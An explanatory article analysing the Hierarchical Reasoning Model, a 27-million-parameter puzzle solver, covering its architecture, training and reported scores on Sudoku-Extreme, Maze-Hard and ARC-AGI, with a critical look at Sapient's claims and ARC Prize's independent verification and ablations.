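# The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's scores on Sudoku-Extreme, Maze-Hard and ARC-AGI

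## What the model does and what the three tests ask

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network for solving grid puzzles. It has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large language models have billions. It takes in a puzzle, updates two internal states many times, and then produces the whole answer at once.

Sapient Intelligence, an AI company based in Singapore, built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) as a step towards artificial general intelligence. Its researchers described HRM in an arXiv preprint posted on 26 June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They reported that it beat much larger language models on hard Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples per task. In the abstract they describe the Sudoku and maze results as "nearly perfect", but their chart shows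 scores of 55.0% on Sudoku and 74.5% on mazes with 1,000 training examples.

### Reasoning in text and in hidden states

Language models usually tackle hard problems by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps as text before they answer. Each new word goes back in as input, so the text also serves as working memory. Wang and colleagues call this "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". They argue that the steps follow a breakdown of the problem devised by people, and that one wrong or misplaced step can derail everything after it. They also say that the method needs a lot of training data and that writing long traces slows the answers. Guan Wang, founder and chief executive of Sapient Intelligence, called chain of thought "only a workaround" in the July 2025 press release announcing that HRM's code was public (Sapient Intelligence, 2025).

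The paper also argues that a Transformer's fixed depth limits the problems it can solve. A Transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Theorists place networks of fixed depth in narrow complexity classes (AC⁰ or TC⁰), which Wang and colleagues take to rule out problems that need many steps in sequence. One such problem is solving a hard Sudoku by trying a digit, following the consequences and undoing the choice if it fails. In their experiments on the large Sudoku set, adding layers to a Transformer improved accuracy, though it stayed far from perfect, and widening the network brought no gain.

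The Hierarchical Reasoning Model gains depth by repeating its computation on hidden states, arrays of numbers inside the network that never become text. The need for depth is a weaker argument against chain of thought than it may look, because a model that writes out its steps also gains computation by running all its layers again for every word. The remaining objections are that chain of thought is fragile and uses too many resources. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, grant that written steps make a model easier to interpret, and Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, note that hidden-state reasoning removes the most accessible audit trail.

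### One segment, step by step

A segment is one full forward pass of HRM. It uses four components, each with its own weights: an input network $f_I$, a fast module $f_L$ ("low-level" in the paper), a slow module $f_H$ ("high-level") and an output network $f_O$. The two modules have the same design, with four Transformer layers each. Wang and colleagues took the idea of two speeds from the brain, where higher areas integrate information over longer timescales.

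First the input network turns each cell of the flattened grid into a vector, a list of 512 numbers:

$$\tilde{x} = f_I(x;\theta_I)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle and $\theta$ stands for a component's weights. At every step $t$ the fast module updates its state $z_L$, using its own previous state, the slow module's state $z_H$ and the puzzle:

$$z_L(t) = f_L\big(z_L(t-1),\ z_H(t-1),\ \tilde{x};\ \theta_L\big)$$

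The slow module updates only once every $T$ steps, when it takes in the state that the fast module has reached:

$$z_H(t) = f_H\big(z_H(t-1),\ z_L(t-1);\ \theta_H\big) \quad \text{for } t = T, 2T, 3T, \dots$$

In between, $z_H$ stays as it was. (In the released code the slow module uses the fast state just computed, which is also how the paper's text describes it, rather than the one from a step earlier.) $T$ fast updates and one slow update make a cycle. After $N$ cycles the output network reads the answer from the slow state alone:

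$$\hat{y} = f_O\big(z_H(NT);\ \theta_O\big)$$

For each cell, HRM's output network assigns a probability to every possible symbol, and the model's answer is the most likely one. HRM produces all the cells at once, whereas a language model fixes the start of its answer before producing the rest.

Wang and colleagues used $N=2$ and $T=2$ in their experiments, so each segment makes two fast updates and then a slow one, and repeats this once. HRM runs at most 16 segments on a puzzle, which makes up to 64 fast and 32 slow updates. Each update is a pass through a four-layer module, so 96 updates amount to 384 layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculates this "effective depth" in *Less is More*, which introduced a smaller successor to HRM.

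Ordinary recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in, tend to settle early: their updates shrink until further steps do almost nothing. HRM's designers say its two speeds address this. The fast module settles towards a local equilibrium, then the slow module updates and gives the fast module a new target to settle towards. The fast module has little room to settle with only two updates per cycle, so this explanation perhaps describes the motivation for the design better than what the trained network does. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several later studies that question whether the two-module design matters.

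### The outer loop and how HRM learns

Every segment ends in a complete candidate answer, and HRM can then go round again. This repetition is the outer loop. Segment $m$ receives the same puzzle $x$ and the pair of hidden states, $z^{m-1}$, that the last segment left behind:

$$(z^m, \hat{y}^m) = \text{HRM}(z^{m-1}, x;\theta)$$

The candidate grid itself does not go back in. Only the hidden states do.

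During training, the program compares the candidate from every segment with the correct answer. It computes a loss, a number that rises as HRM gives less probability to the right symbols, and adjusts the weights before the next segment begins. Wang and colleagues call this deep supervision. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, explain that it is needed because one correct answer per puzzle is a sparse signal for such a long computation. Computing a loss after each segment also trains HRM to bring whatever state it receives nearer to a solution.

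Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The standard method for a looped network, backpropagation through time, traces the error back through every step. It has to store every intermediate state, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Ren and Liu point out that total computation would grow with the square of the length if training traced each segment's loss back to the start.

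HRM uses a one-step gradient. Training traces the error from the output network through the last slow update and the last fast update to the input embedding, and treats everything earlier as a constant. It therefore stores no intermediate values from the first four of the six module calls in a segment. The program also stops the error from passing back to the previous segment, so memory use stays the same however long HRM runs.

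The mathematical justification starts from a fixed point, a state that a further update would leave unchanged. At such a point the implicit function theorem gives the exact gradient without the history. The formula contains a matrix inverse that expands into a series,

$$(I-J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \dots$$

where $J$ describes how the result of an update depends on the state before it. HRM keeps the first term, $I$, and drops the others. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that nothing guarantees a fixed point, least of all after four module calls. The paper's own plot of convergence comes from a run with seven cycles of seven steps, and even there the slow state was still moving at every step. The shortcut evidently trains a working network, but the theorem does not explain why. Ge and colleagues offer a reading that needs no fixed point. They compare HRM's training with that of diffusion models,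 image generators that learn to recover a clean picture from a noisy one: HRM likewise learns to go from a half-finished state straight to the answer.

HRM also learns when to stop. After each segment, a small additional output layer computes two values from the slow state, one for halting and one for continuing. The training target for the halt value is 1 if every cell of the current answer is right and 0 otherwise. The target for the continue value is the higher of the two values that HRM predicts one segment later. In training, HRM stops when the halt value exceeds the continue value or when it reaches the limit of 16 segments. Occasionally, a random minimum of two or more segments is set so that HRM also trains on longer runs.

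Stopping early saves a lot of training time because a new puzzle can replace one that has halted. On Sudoku-Extreme, the average was below two segments per puzzle, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau. But Ge and colleagues found that the released code ignores the learned stopping rule during evaluation and runs the maximum number of segments. It does this so that all the puzzles in a batch finish together, according to a comment in the copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

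### Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

A Sudoku is a 9×9 grid in which every row, column and 3×3 block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. HRM's answer counts as correct only if every cell matches the puzzle's unique solution, a measure called exact accuracy.

Wang and colleagues built their own collection of Sudoku puzzles because they found the usual ones too easy. Elementary techniques solve every puzzle in the popular Kaggle set. Puzzles with only 17 clues, the fewest that can fix a unique solution, are easier than they look because each clue has to be highly informative. The new pool combines 1,149,158 puzzles from these easy sources with 3,104,157 that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally difficult. The team kept about a tenth for testing and made sure that no test puzzle was an altered copy of a training puzzle, such as one with its digits relabelled. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000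 of the training puzzles and Sudoku-Extreme-Full has all 3,831,994, so a result on one is weak evidence about the other.

The team measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a fast solver program, had to abandon a guess and backtrack. Sudoku-Extreme averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a benchmark of handmade puzzles. A puzzle that leaves a program almost nothing to guess can still be hard for people if it requires an insight they struggle to find. Sakana AI (2025), the company that released Sudoku-Bench, describes the benchmark's hardest puzzles as extremely difficult even for professional solvers.

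Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes, 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The team kept only mazes whose shortest route from start to goal is longer than 110 steps. An answer is correct if its path connects start and goal without crossing a wall and no shorter path exists. Scoring by the share of correct cells would overstate any model's ability, because most cells are walls and floor that stay unchanged, and a network can get nearly all of them right while drawing a broken path. The copy of the code on Hugging Face scores the output by comparing it with one stored answer, cell by cell, so it would mark a different but equally short route wrong.

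### ARC-AGI and its data sets

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each task has its own hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. For example, the rule might be that every enclosed area turns yellow. The solver sees usually two or three demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output that the rule produces. It then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the right output. Because the rule changes from task to task, skill at one task may not carry over to the next.

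That first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its tasks more often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context. People can still solve these tasks, but the AI systems of the time did far worse on them than on the first version.

Each version has several sets of tasks, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an August 2025 analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. Researchers train on the public training set and score their own systems on the public evaluation set, each of which has 400 tasks in ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set off the internet and uses it to verify claimed scores. Its check of HRM used 100 such tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and 120 for ARC-AGI-2. The set is called semi-private because its tasks pass through other companies' servers whenever ARC Prize tests a commercial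 model, so ARC Prize cannot guarantee that they stay secret. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the public and semi-private sets for ARC-AGI-2 but not for ARC-AGI-1, so some difference between the two ARC-AGI-1 scores is to be expected.

### Augmentation and the puzzle identifier

A thousand examples is very little for a neural network, and for two of the three tests HRM trains on many more. The extra examples come from augmentation, which transforms a puzzle in ways that keep its logic. Swapping all the 3s with all the 7s in a Sudoku, or exchanging whole bands of rows, leaves a valid puzzle with a known solution. Rodrigues and Kang, following Sapient's procedure, made 1,000 variants of each of the 1,000 training puzzles, for a total of 1,001,000 including the originals. Wang and colleagues shifted, rotated and flipped the ARC-AGI grids and permuted their colours, but used no augmentation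 for the mazes.

On ARC-AGI, HRM also uses the variants at test time. It predicts an answer for 1,000 transformed versions of each test input, the program reverses each transformation, and the two most common grids become the two attempts. HRM runs only once on each Sudoku or maze.

A language model typically receives all of a task's demonstration pairs in its prompt, along with the new input, and can compare them. HRM instead receives one input grid and a puzzle identifier, a code for the task and the augmentation applied to it. The program uses the identifier to select a learned vector, which it places in front of the grid's own vectors. ARC Prize stresses that HRM receives nothing else, so it never has the task's other examples together in its input.

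The network therefore has to learn the rule during training. If a task turns red shapes blue, each demonstration pair becomes a separate training example under the same identifier, and the loss falls only as HRM learns to associate that identifier with turning red into blue. If an augmentation replaces red with green and blue with yellow, the correct change is from green to yellow, so that variant needs its own identifier.

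HRM must therefore train on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it will be tested on. For ARC-AGI-1, the training data covered 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from the related ConceptARC collection, and the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize considers this a major limitation. HRM cannot attempt a task whose identifier was not in its training data, so it needs more training before each new set of tasks. ARC Prize does not consider training on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs a leak, because the correct outputs for those tasks' test inputs were not used in training.

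Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that in earlier versions they had tried the more usual arrangement of showing HRM the other examples. They said this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like tasks, but using identifiers worked significantly better on the small official collection. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

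## The scores in Sapient's paper

Wang and colleagues summarise their results in a chart on the paper's first page. It compares HRM with a plain Transformer that the team trained and three language models from early 2025 that reason by chain of thought: OpenAI's o3-mini at its high effort setting, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1. The chart gives the percentage of tasks or puzzles each model solved.

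| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain Transformer | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

HRM had the highest score on every test. It beat o3-mini-high by 5.8 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.0 points on ARC-AGI-2. On Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, every other system scored zero.

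The plain Transformer has eight layers and is the same size as HRM. The team trained it from scratch on the same examples with the same procedure, and it answers directly, without a chain of thought. On ARC-AGI-1 it matched a network that Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had designed specifically for ARC puzzles, which also had no pretraining. Wang and colleagues credit the switch from this Transformer to HRM with "more than a twofold performance improvement" on ARC-AGI-1, though HRM's score of 40.3 is only 1.9 times the Transformer's 21.0. The switch also introduced at least two changes at once, the two-speed modules and the learned stopping rule. ARC Prize later tested such components separately.

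### Where "nearly perfect" comes from

In the abstract, Wang and colleagues write that HRM needs only 1,000 training samples, and in the next sentence that it achieves "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku and mazes. Most readers will conclude that 1,000 samples were enough for that performance. The introduction makes this link outright, following a sentence that opens with 1,000 examples by one about near-perfect accuracy on 30×30 mazes and on "Sudoku-Extreme Full". But Sudoku-Extreme Full has 3.8 million training puzzles, and HRM got 45% of the test puzzles wrong when it was trained on 1,000.

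The near-perfect Sudoku result comes from an experiment on depth. The team trained HRM, a Transformer and a recurrent Transformer (one that passes its state through the same layers repeatedly) on the full set, and plotted accuracy against the number of layers computed, from 8 to 512. The two Transformers levelled off, while HRM came close to 100%. The paper gives no exact score for HRM on the full set, but the accuracy axis of a second plot, from the experiments on the stopping rule, is labelled from 82.5% to 100%, so "near-perfect" seems fair for the best full-data runs.

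The team reasonably used the larger set here to help the networks converge and to keep overfitting (learning the training puzzles without learning to solve new ones) from distorting the comparison. The results also provide some evidence about the design, because the eight-layer Transformer reached only 16.9% on the full set, solving some of the easy puzzles. HRM was far ahead with both 1,000 and 3.8 million puzzles.

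The extra data may not account for the whole rise from 55.0%. The instructions published with Wang and colleagues' code give a separate command for the full set, which uses eight fast updates per cycle instead of the usual two, and a limit of eight segments instead of the usual 16. This command also trains the model for far longer, with 100 passes through 3.8 million puzzles, or about 383 million presentations, compared with about 20 million for the small set.

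HRM's only maze score in the paper is 74.5%, and the paper describes no maze training set with more than 1,000 examples. HRM failed on about one maze in four, so the result does not support the description "nearly perfect". The score is still high compared with earlier work. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Lehnert and colleagues, who trained a Transformer with 175 million parameters on a million mazes of the same size. That model scored below 20% even when one correct path in 64 tries counted as a success. HRM had one try per maze, and its mazes had passed an extra filter for long routes.

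### What counts as 1,000 examples

The paper's figure of about 1,000 training examples means something different on each test. It is the actual number of examples only for the mazes, which the team did not augment, although rotating or mirroring a maze leaves its shortest route intact.

HRM trains on about a million boards for Sudoku-Extreme, all derived from 1,000 solved puzzles, so the claim of small-sample learning holds in the sense that nobody had to supply more solutions. But HRM's designers had to know which changes leave a Sudoku valid, and that knowledge may help a great deal. On the page for *sudoku dit extreme 1k*, a small diffusion model for the same puzzles, its developer reports that when the network trained on the 1,000 raw boards, it memorised them and solved 0.1% of the test puzzles. The figure does not carry over to HRM, which is a different network, but it shows how little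 a network can learn from 1,000 unaltered boards.

Training was long even though the number of examples was small. The published command for Sudoku-Extreme runs for 20,000 epochs. *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints* reports 52,080 training steps, with 384 puzzles in each batch, for an independent repeat run that reached 53%. That comes to about 20 million puzzles, counting repeats and variants, or 1,000 per epoch, so each epoch apparently uses one variant of each original puzzle.

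The chart lists 960 training examples for ARC-AGI-1 and 1,120 for ARC-AGI-2, where each example is a whole task. A typical task has two or three demonstration pairs, so the 960 tasks contain roughly two to three thousand pairs before augmentation. The program then generates up to 1,000 variants of each task.

Both totals include the evaluation tasks. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues write that they start from "all input-output example pairs in the training and the evaluation sets". ARC Prize confirmed that HRM saw only the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, although the paper's wording could also be read to include the answers to the test questions.

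### The vote on ARC-AGI

HRM's ARC scores are based on two attempts at each test input, which are the two most common answers across 1,000 variants of that input. Each run uses the maximum of 16 segments, so one question takes up to 16,000.

A correct answer can win with a minority of the votes. If 180 of the 1,000 outputs agree on one grid, 140 agree on another, and the remaining 680 are scattered over hundreds of others, the program submits the first two. HRM gets credit if either is right, even though most of its answers were wrong. This works because mistakes tend to differ from one variant to the next, while correct answers are all the same. The 40.3% therefore measures the network together with its voting procedure, and the paper does not give the score for a single unaugmented run.

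Letting HRM run for more segments at test time, without retraining, raised its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme-Full. A model trained with at most eight segments improved further when it was allowed 16. On ARC-AGI the gain was minimal, which Wang and colleagues attributed to ARC solutions needing only a few transformations.

### How the language models got their scores

Wang and colleagues took the language models' ARC-AGI scores from the official leaderboard instead of running the models themselves. ARC Prize tests models for the leaderboard on its semi-private tasks, while HRM's scores are on the public evaluation set.

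Sapient also chose which models to show, and its chart leaves out three systems that had scored above HRM's 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues list the top scores as of 14 May 2025, six weeks before the HRM preprint. Their figures for o3-mini-high and Claude 3.7 match those in the HRM chart, but they also list OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, both at medium effort, at 41.8% and 53.0%. The ARChitects, a team whose system won the 2024 ARC Prize competition, reached 56.0%. The abstract is right that HRM beat "much larger models", but HRM did not beat the best ones then on the leaderboard.

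On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5.0%, higher than anything on that list, where the top score was 3.0%. These scores are too low to be strong evidence. Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can get that far through noise or patterns that happen to fit. HRM's score is right at that threshold, and all the others are below it.

There was no leaderboard for Sudoku or the mazes, so the team tested the language models through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let a program send questions to a model. Wang and colleagues report almost nothing else about these tests. They give no prompts, and they do not explain how they turned a grid into text or whether the models saw any worked examples. They also do not say whether the models could run code, which matters because a model that can run code could write an ordinary Sudoku solver.

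The paper also gives little information about token limits. Its chart labels Claude "8K" on all four tests, and the introduction calls this an 8K context, which suggests a limit of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A limit of that size could decide the result. A 30×30 maze has 900 cells, so copying out the finished grid would use a good part of the limit, and a written search through a Sudoku with 22 backtracks could easily use all of it. If the limit cut an answer off, the model would score zero even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. The paper gives no token limit for o3-mini or R1.

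The number of puzzles behind each 0.0 is missing too. The held-out Sudoku puzzles number more than 420,000, and the team presumably did not pay to send them all. Sample size matters for a score of zero. If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails all of $n$ puzzles is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that can solve 14% of the puzzles has about a one-in-twenty chance of scoring zero on a sample of 20, as does a model that can solve only 0.3% on a sample of 1,000. Even the smaller sample would leave the language models far behind HRM's 55.0%, so the ranking is probably correct for the settings the team used. The stronger claim in the chart's caption, that these models "failed completely", depends on details the paper leaves out. Elsewhere the team makes the slightly weaker claim that the baselines "almost never" solve the puzzles.

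Even with better documentation, the comparison would be between two very different kinds of system. The team trained a separate HRM for each test, so the one that solves Sudoku cannot solve a maze, and neither can process a written question. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), a paper on building HRM's modules into a small language model, describes the original as a "task-specific reasoning engine" trained on small puzzle collections. The language models had no such training for these puzzles and relied on whatever instructions they were given.

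The comparison shows that a network with 27 million parameters, given the right training, can solve puzzles that large general models of early 2025 could not solve by writing out their reasoning. This is good evidence that size is not essential for this kind of problem, but poor evidence that hidden-state reasoning beats chain of thought, because the systems also differ in training data, purpose and how they receive the puzzle. A fairer test of the two methods would train a language model on the same 1,000 puzzles with written solutions, which the paper does not do. The plain Transformer is a much better control for judging HRM's design, so its zeros on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard are more informative than the language models' zeros.

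### The code and the checkpoints

The repository that Sapient made public in July 2025 contains the scripts that build each data set, the training program, and a notebook for computing the final ARC scores. Sapient also offers the data for download on Hugging Face, where it uses the name Sapient AI. The downloads include 4.25 million Sudoku puzzles, the 2,000 mazes, and a smaller Sudoku set, added later, with about 21,100 puzzles.

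Sapient released three checkpoints, files of trained weights that others can run without repeating the training. They cover ARC-AGI-2, Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, the last two from the runs with 1,000 examples. Sapient did not release a checkpoint for the full Sudoku set, on which the "nearly perfect" claim is based. It did not release one for ARC-AGI-1 either, so anyone who wanted to check the 40.3% had to train HRM first.

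The ARC-AGI-2 file, imone's *HRM-checkpoint-ARC-2* (imone is the user name of the person who uploaded it), takes up 2.25 GB. That is surprisingly large. At the usual four bytes per number, 27 million parameters need only about 0.11 GB. The puzzle identifiers almost certainly explain the rest, because HRM stores a learned vector of 512 numbers for each variant of each task:

$$1{,}120 \times 1{,}000 \times 512 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.3 \text{ GB}$$

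The match is not exact, perhaps because some tasks have fewer than 1,000 distinct variants. By this count, the ARC version of HRM has learned roughly 20 times as many numbers as the advertised 27 million. It uses only one identifier vector at a time, so the network doing the computation is as small as Sapient describes. But the larger figure matters for how much the system can memorise about each task.

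Training is cheap by the standards of language models. In the instructions, Wang and colleagues give these approximate times:

| Training run | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 8 GPUs | 24 hours |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 8 GPUs | 24 hours (8 are often enough) |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 8 GPUs | 10 minutes |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 1 laptop GPU (RTX 4070) | 10 hours |
| Maze-Hard | 8 GPUs | 1 hour |
| Full Sudoku set | 8 GPUs | 2 hours |

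The instructions warn that accuracy in the small-sample runs typically varies by about two points either way. HRM leads o3-mini-high by two points on ARC-AGI-2, so another run of the same code might well have erased that lead. Variation of that size makes no difference to the Sudoku and maze comparisons. The chart has no error bars, and the paper does not state how many runs each figure is based on.

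The second warning is that overfitting late in training on Sudoku-Extreme can cause numerical instability. Wang and colleagues advise stopping once accuracy on the training puzzles approaches 100%. HRM can therefore solve almost every board it trains on while still failing nearly half of the new ones, even with a million variants to learn from. The advice also makes the score depend on when training stops. The published command tests the model every 2,000 epochs, or ten times in a full run, and Wang and colleagues do not say which test produced the 55.0%. Picking the best of the ten would bias the figure upwards, though probably not by much.

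Sapient has since used the name HRM for a language model with one billion parameters, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *HRM-Text*. That model is a different system, and its scores on language benchmarks such as ARC-C (a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI) have no bearing on the Sudoku, maze and ARC-AGI results.

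## ARC Prize's test on hidden tasks

In August 2025, ARC Prize reported HRM's results on its semi-private tasks. ARC Prize tests a system on these tasks only if the code is open source and a run costs less than $10,000 and finishes within 12 hours.

| Test | Tasks | Score | Run time | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 32% | 9 h 16 min | $148.50 | $1.48 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 2% | 12 h 35 min | $201 | $1.68 |

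The ARC-AGI-2 run went over the time limit. ARC Prize still counted it as valid because ARC Prize itself had chosen to include ten optional checkpoints, which added about 50 minutes.

These costs are high for such a small network because each run had to train HRM on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs before producing answers. OpenAI's o4-mini doesn't need this training. At medium effort, it scored 2.3% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and cost $0.23 per task, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

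ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for a model of this size, though not state of the art. It did not consider the 2% meaningful progress on ARC-AGI-2.

### How much the scores fell

HRM's score fell from 40.3% on the public tasks to 32% on the hidden ones for ARC-AGI-1, and from 5.0% to 2% for ARC-AGI-2. Some of this could be luck, since a different selection of tasks would have given a different score. For a system that solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error (the typical size of that luck) is

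$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.5 percentage points for HRM's score of 40.3% on 400 tasks and 4.7 points for its score of 32% on 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so the drop of 8.3 points is only 1.6 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard for HRM, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in nine. The 95% interval for the true change runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 19.

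The ARC-AGI-2 scores are even less informative. On 120 tasks, 5.0% is six solved tasks and 2% is about two. If eight solved tasks were divided at random between two sets of equal size, the split would be at least as uneven as six to two more than a quarter of the time.

Even a real drop on ARC-AGI-1 would not necessarily mean that something was wrong with HRM, because the benchmark's sets are not matched in difficulty. Chollet and colleagues write that the public evaluation set has generally proved easier than the fully private one used in competitions. ARC Prize, which puts the public score at 41% and so counts a drop of nine points, expected some decline but judged this one to be "on the high side of normal variation". A real drop on ARC-AGI-2 would be harder to attribute to a difference in difficulty, since the average accuracy of human testers differs by at most one point between its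 sets.

HRM's score of 32% on the hidden tasks rules out a collapse in performance. ARC Prize would have expected perhaps 10% or less from a system overfitted to the public set, and a system with a true success rate of 10% would practically never solve 32 tasks out of 100. Because HRM trains afresh for each set of tasks, any such overfitting would have come mostly from design settings that happened to suit the public tasks.

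### The lead over o3-mini-high

Sapient's chart lists o3-mini-high at 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The list by Chollet and colleagues confirms that these are semi-private results. HRM scored 32% and 2% on the same sets, so the lead it has in Sapient's chart disappears, and o3-mini-high is ahead by 2.5 points and 1 point.

Those gaps are too small to show that o3-mini-high is better than HRM. With 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference on ARC-AGI-1 is nearly 7 points if the two results are treated as independent. HRM scored higher than Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. ARC Prize noted in April 2025 that typical models using a single chain of thought levelled off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1. HRM reached about the same level with 27 million parameters and no text.

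OpenAI's o3 at medium effort scored 53%, well above the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, even though ARC Prize marked seven of the 100 tasks wrong because o3 returned no answer.

### Which parts of HRM earn the score

ARC Prize also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much that part affects the score. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led this work. The team used the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where the full system scored 41%.

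To test the two-module design, the team replaced HRM's network with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline, including the outer loop, the augmentation and the vote. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, or some 20 of the 400 tasks, although nobody had tuned its settings. With a single segment, the two networks scored about the same. With more segments, HRM scored higher than the transformer, but the gap narrowed as the number grew. HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of its advantage.

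The team also varied the number of fast and slow steps inside a segment. The original model used two of each, and the score fell with either more or fewer. If HRM's ability came from the exchange between its slow planning module and its fast computation module, one might expect more exchanges to raise the score.

The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing two segments instead of one during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. The learned stopping rule beat a fixed run of 16 segments by only a few points, though it saved steps in training.

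These results probably explain why the plain Transformer in Sapient's chart scored only 21.0%. It seems to have answered in a single pass. In ARC Prize's experiments, both architectures scored about half as much when trained with one segment as with eight, which would put a single-pass Transformer at roughly 20%. Wang and colleagues had therefore changed both the architecture and the looping. When ARC Prize changed only the architecture, most of the 19-point gap disappeared.

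The loop helps mainly during training. The team trained one model with up to 16 segments and then let it use 1, 4, 8 or 16 at test time. Even with one segment at test time, it scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Additional segments at test time helped much less. Wang and colleagues also found that running HRM for longer brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI. This counts against the idea that HRM solves these tasks by running for a long time on each one, since a network trained with the loop can produce most of its correct answers without repeating the loop at test time.

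Augmentation was important too, but HRM needed less of it than Wang and colleagues used. Its score was close to the maximum with 300 variants of each task instead of 1,000, and within 4% of the maximum with 30. The variants helped more in training than in voting. Models trained on many variants scored only slightly lower when the team used fewer predictions in the vote.

### Learning the test tasks during training

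In another experiment, ARC Prize trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the 560 separate training tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so HRM kept about three-quarters of its original score.

ARC Prize concluded that HRM is a form of test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on the examples that come with the tasks it has to solve. Most such systems start from a network already trained on other data, but HRM starts with an untrained one. By the end of training, the weights contain something like a small program for each task, and the identifier selects which one to run. ARC Prize considers this approach fundamentally similar to the earlier ARC system by Liao and Gu, which trains on one task at a time and solves 21% of the public evaluation tasks with two attempts.

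The experiment did not remove all learning across tasks, because the 400 evaluation tasks could still help one another. Training a separate HRM for each task would show how much this mattered, but ARC Prize did not have time to do it. It guessed that the score would be close to Liao and Gu's 21%. If that is right, about 10 of HRM's 41 points come from the separate training tasks and another 10 from the other evaluation tasks. About half of HRM's score would then depend on learning across tasks, which is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's headline finding that such transfer has limited benefits.

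Although HRM trains on evaluation tasks, ARC Prize found no data leakage, because the model trains only on the tasks' demonstration pairs. A language model gets the same pairs in its prompt, so HRM has no extra information about each task. Training on the whole set at once does give HRM an unusual advantage, since a language model normally sees each task on its own.

HRM's 32% score on the hidden tasks is further evidence against leakage. The answers to these tasks are not online, so Sapient could not have included them in its training data by accident. By contrast, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the training data for a preview version of o3 had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. OpenAI did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, but ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public tasks are widely available.

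### The identifier and the vote

Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that replacing the identifiers with a task's examples as HRM's input would be a complex engineering challenge. They were also working on separating training from answering so they could enter HRM in the 2025 ARC Prize competition.

ARC Prize left open how much the identifier contributes to the score. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined this in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a 7-million-parameter successor to HRM that uses the same kind of identifier. They took the trained network that ARC Prize had used to verify TRM and ran it on the 400 public evaluation tasks, changing only the identifiers:

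| Identifier given to TRM | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The correct one | 40.00% |
| The same blank one for every task | 0.00% |
| A random wrong one | 0.00% |

The score of zero follows from the design, since a person who saw only the test grid, without any demonstrations, could not know the rule either. The experiment shows that TRM gets the rule from the identifier and cannot work it out from the grid. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier acts as a key to a stored program, which the rest of the network carries out. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only the network's answers, not its internal workings. HRM receives its tasks in the same way, so it would very likely fail the same test.

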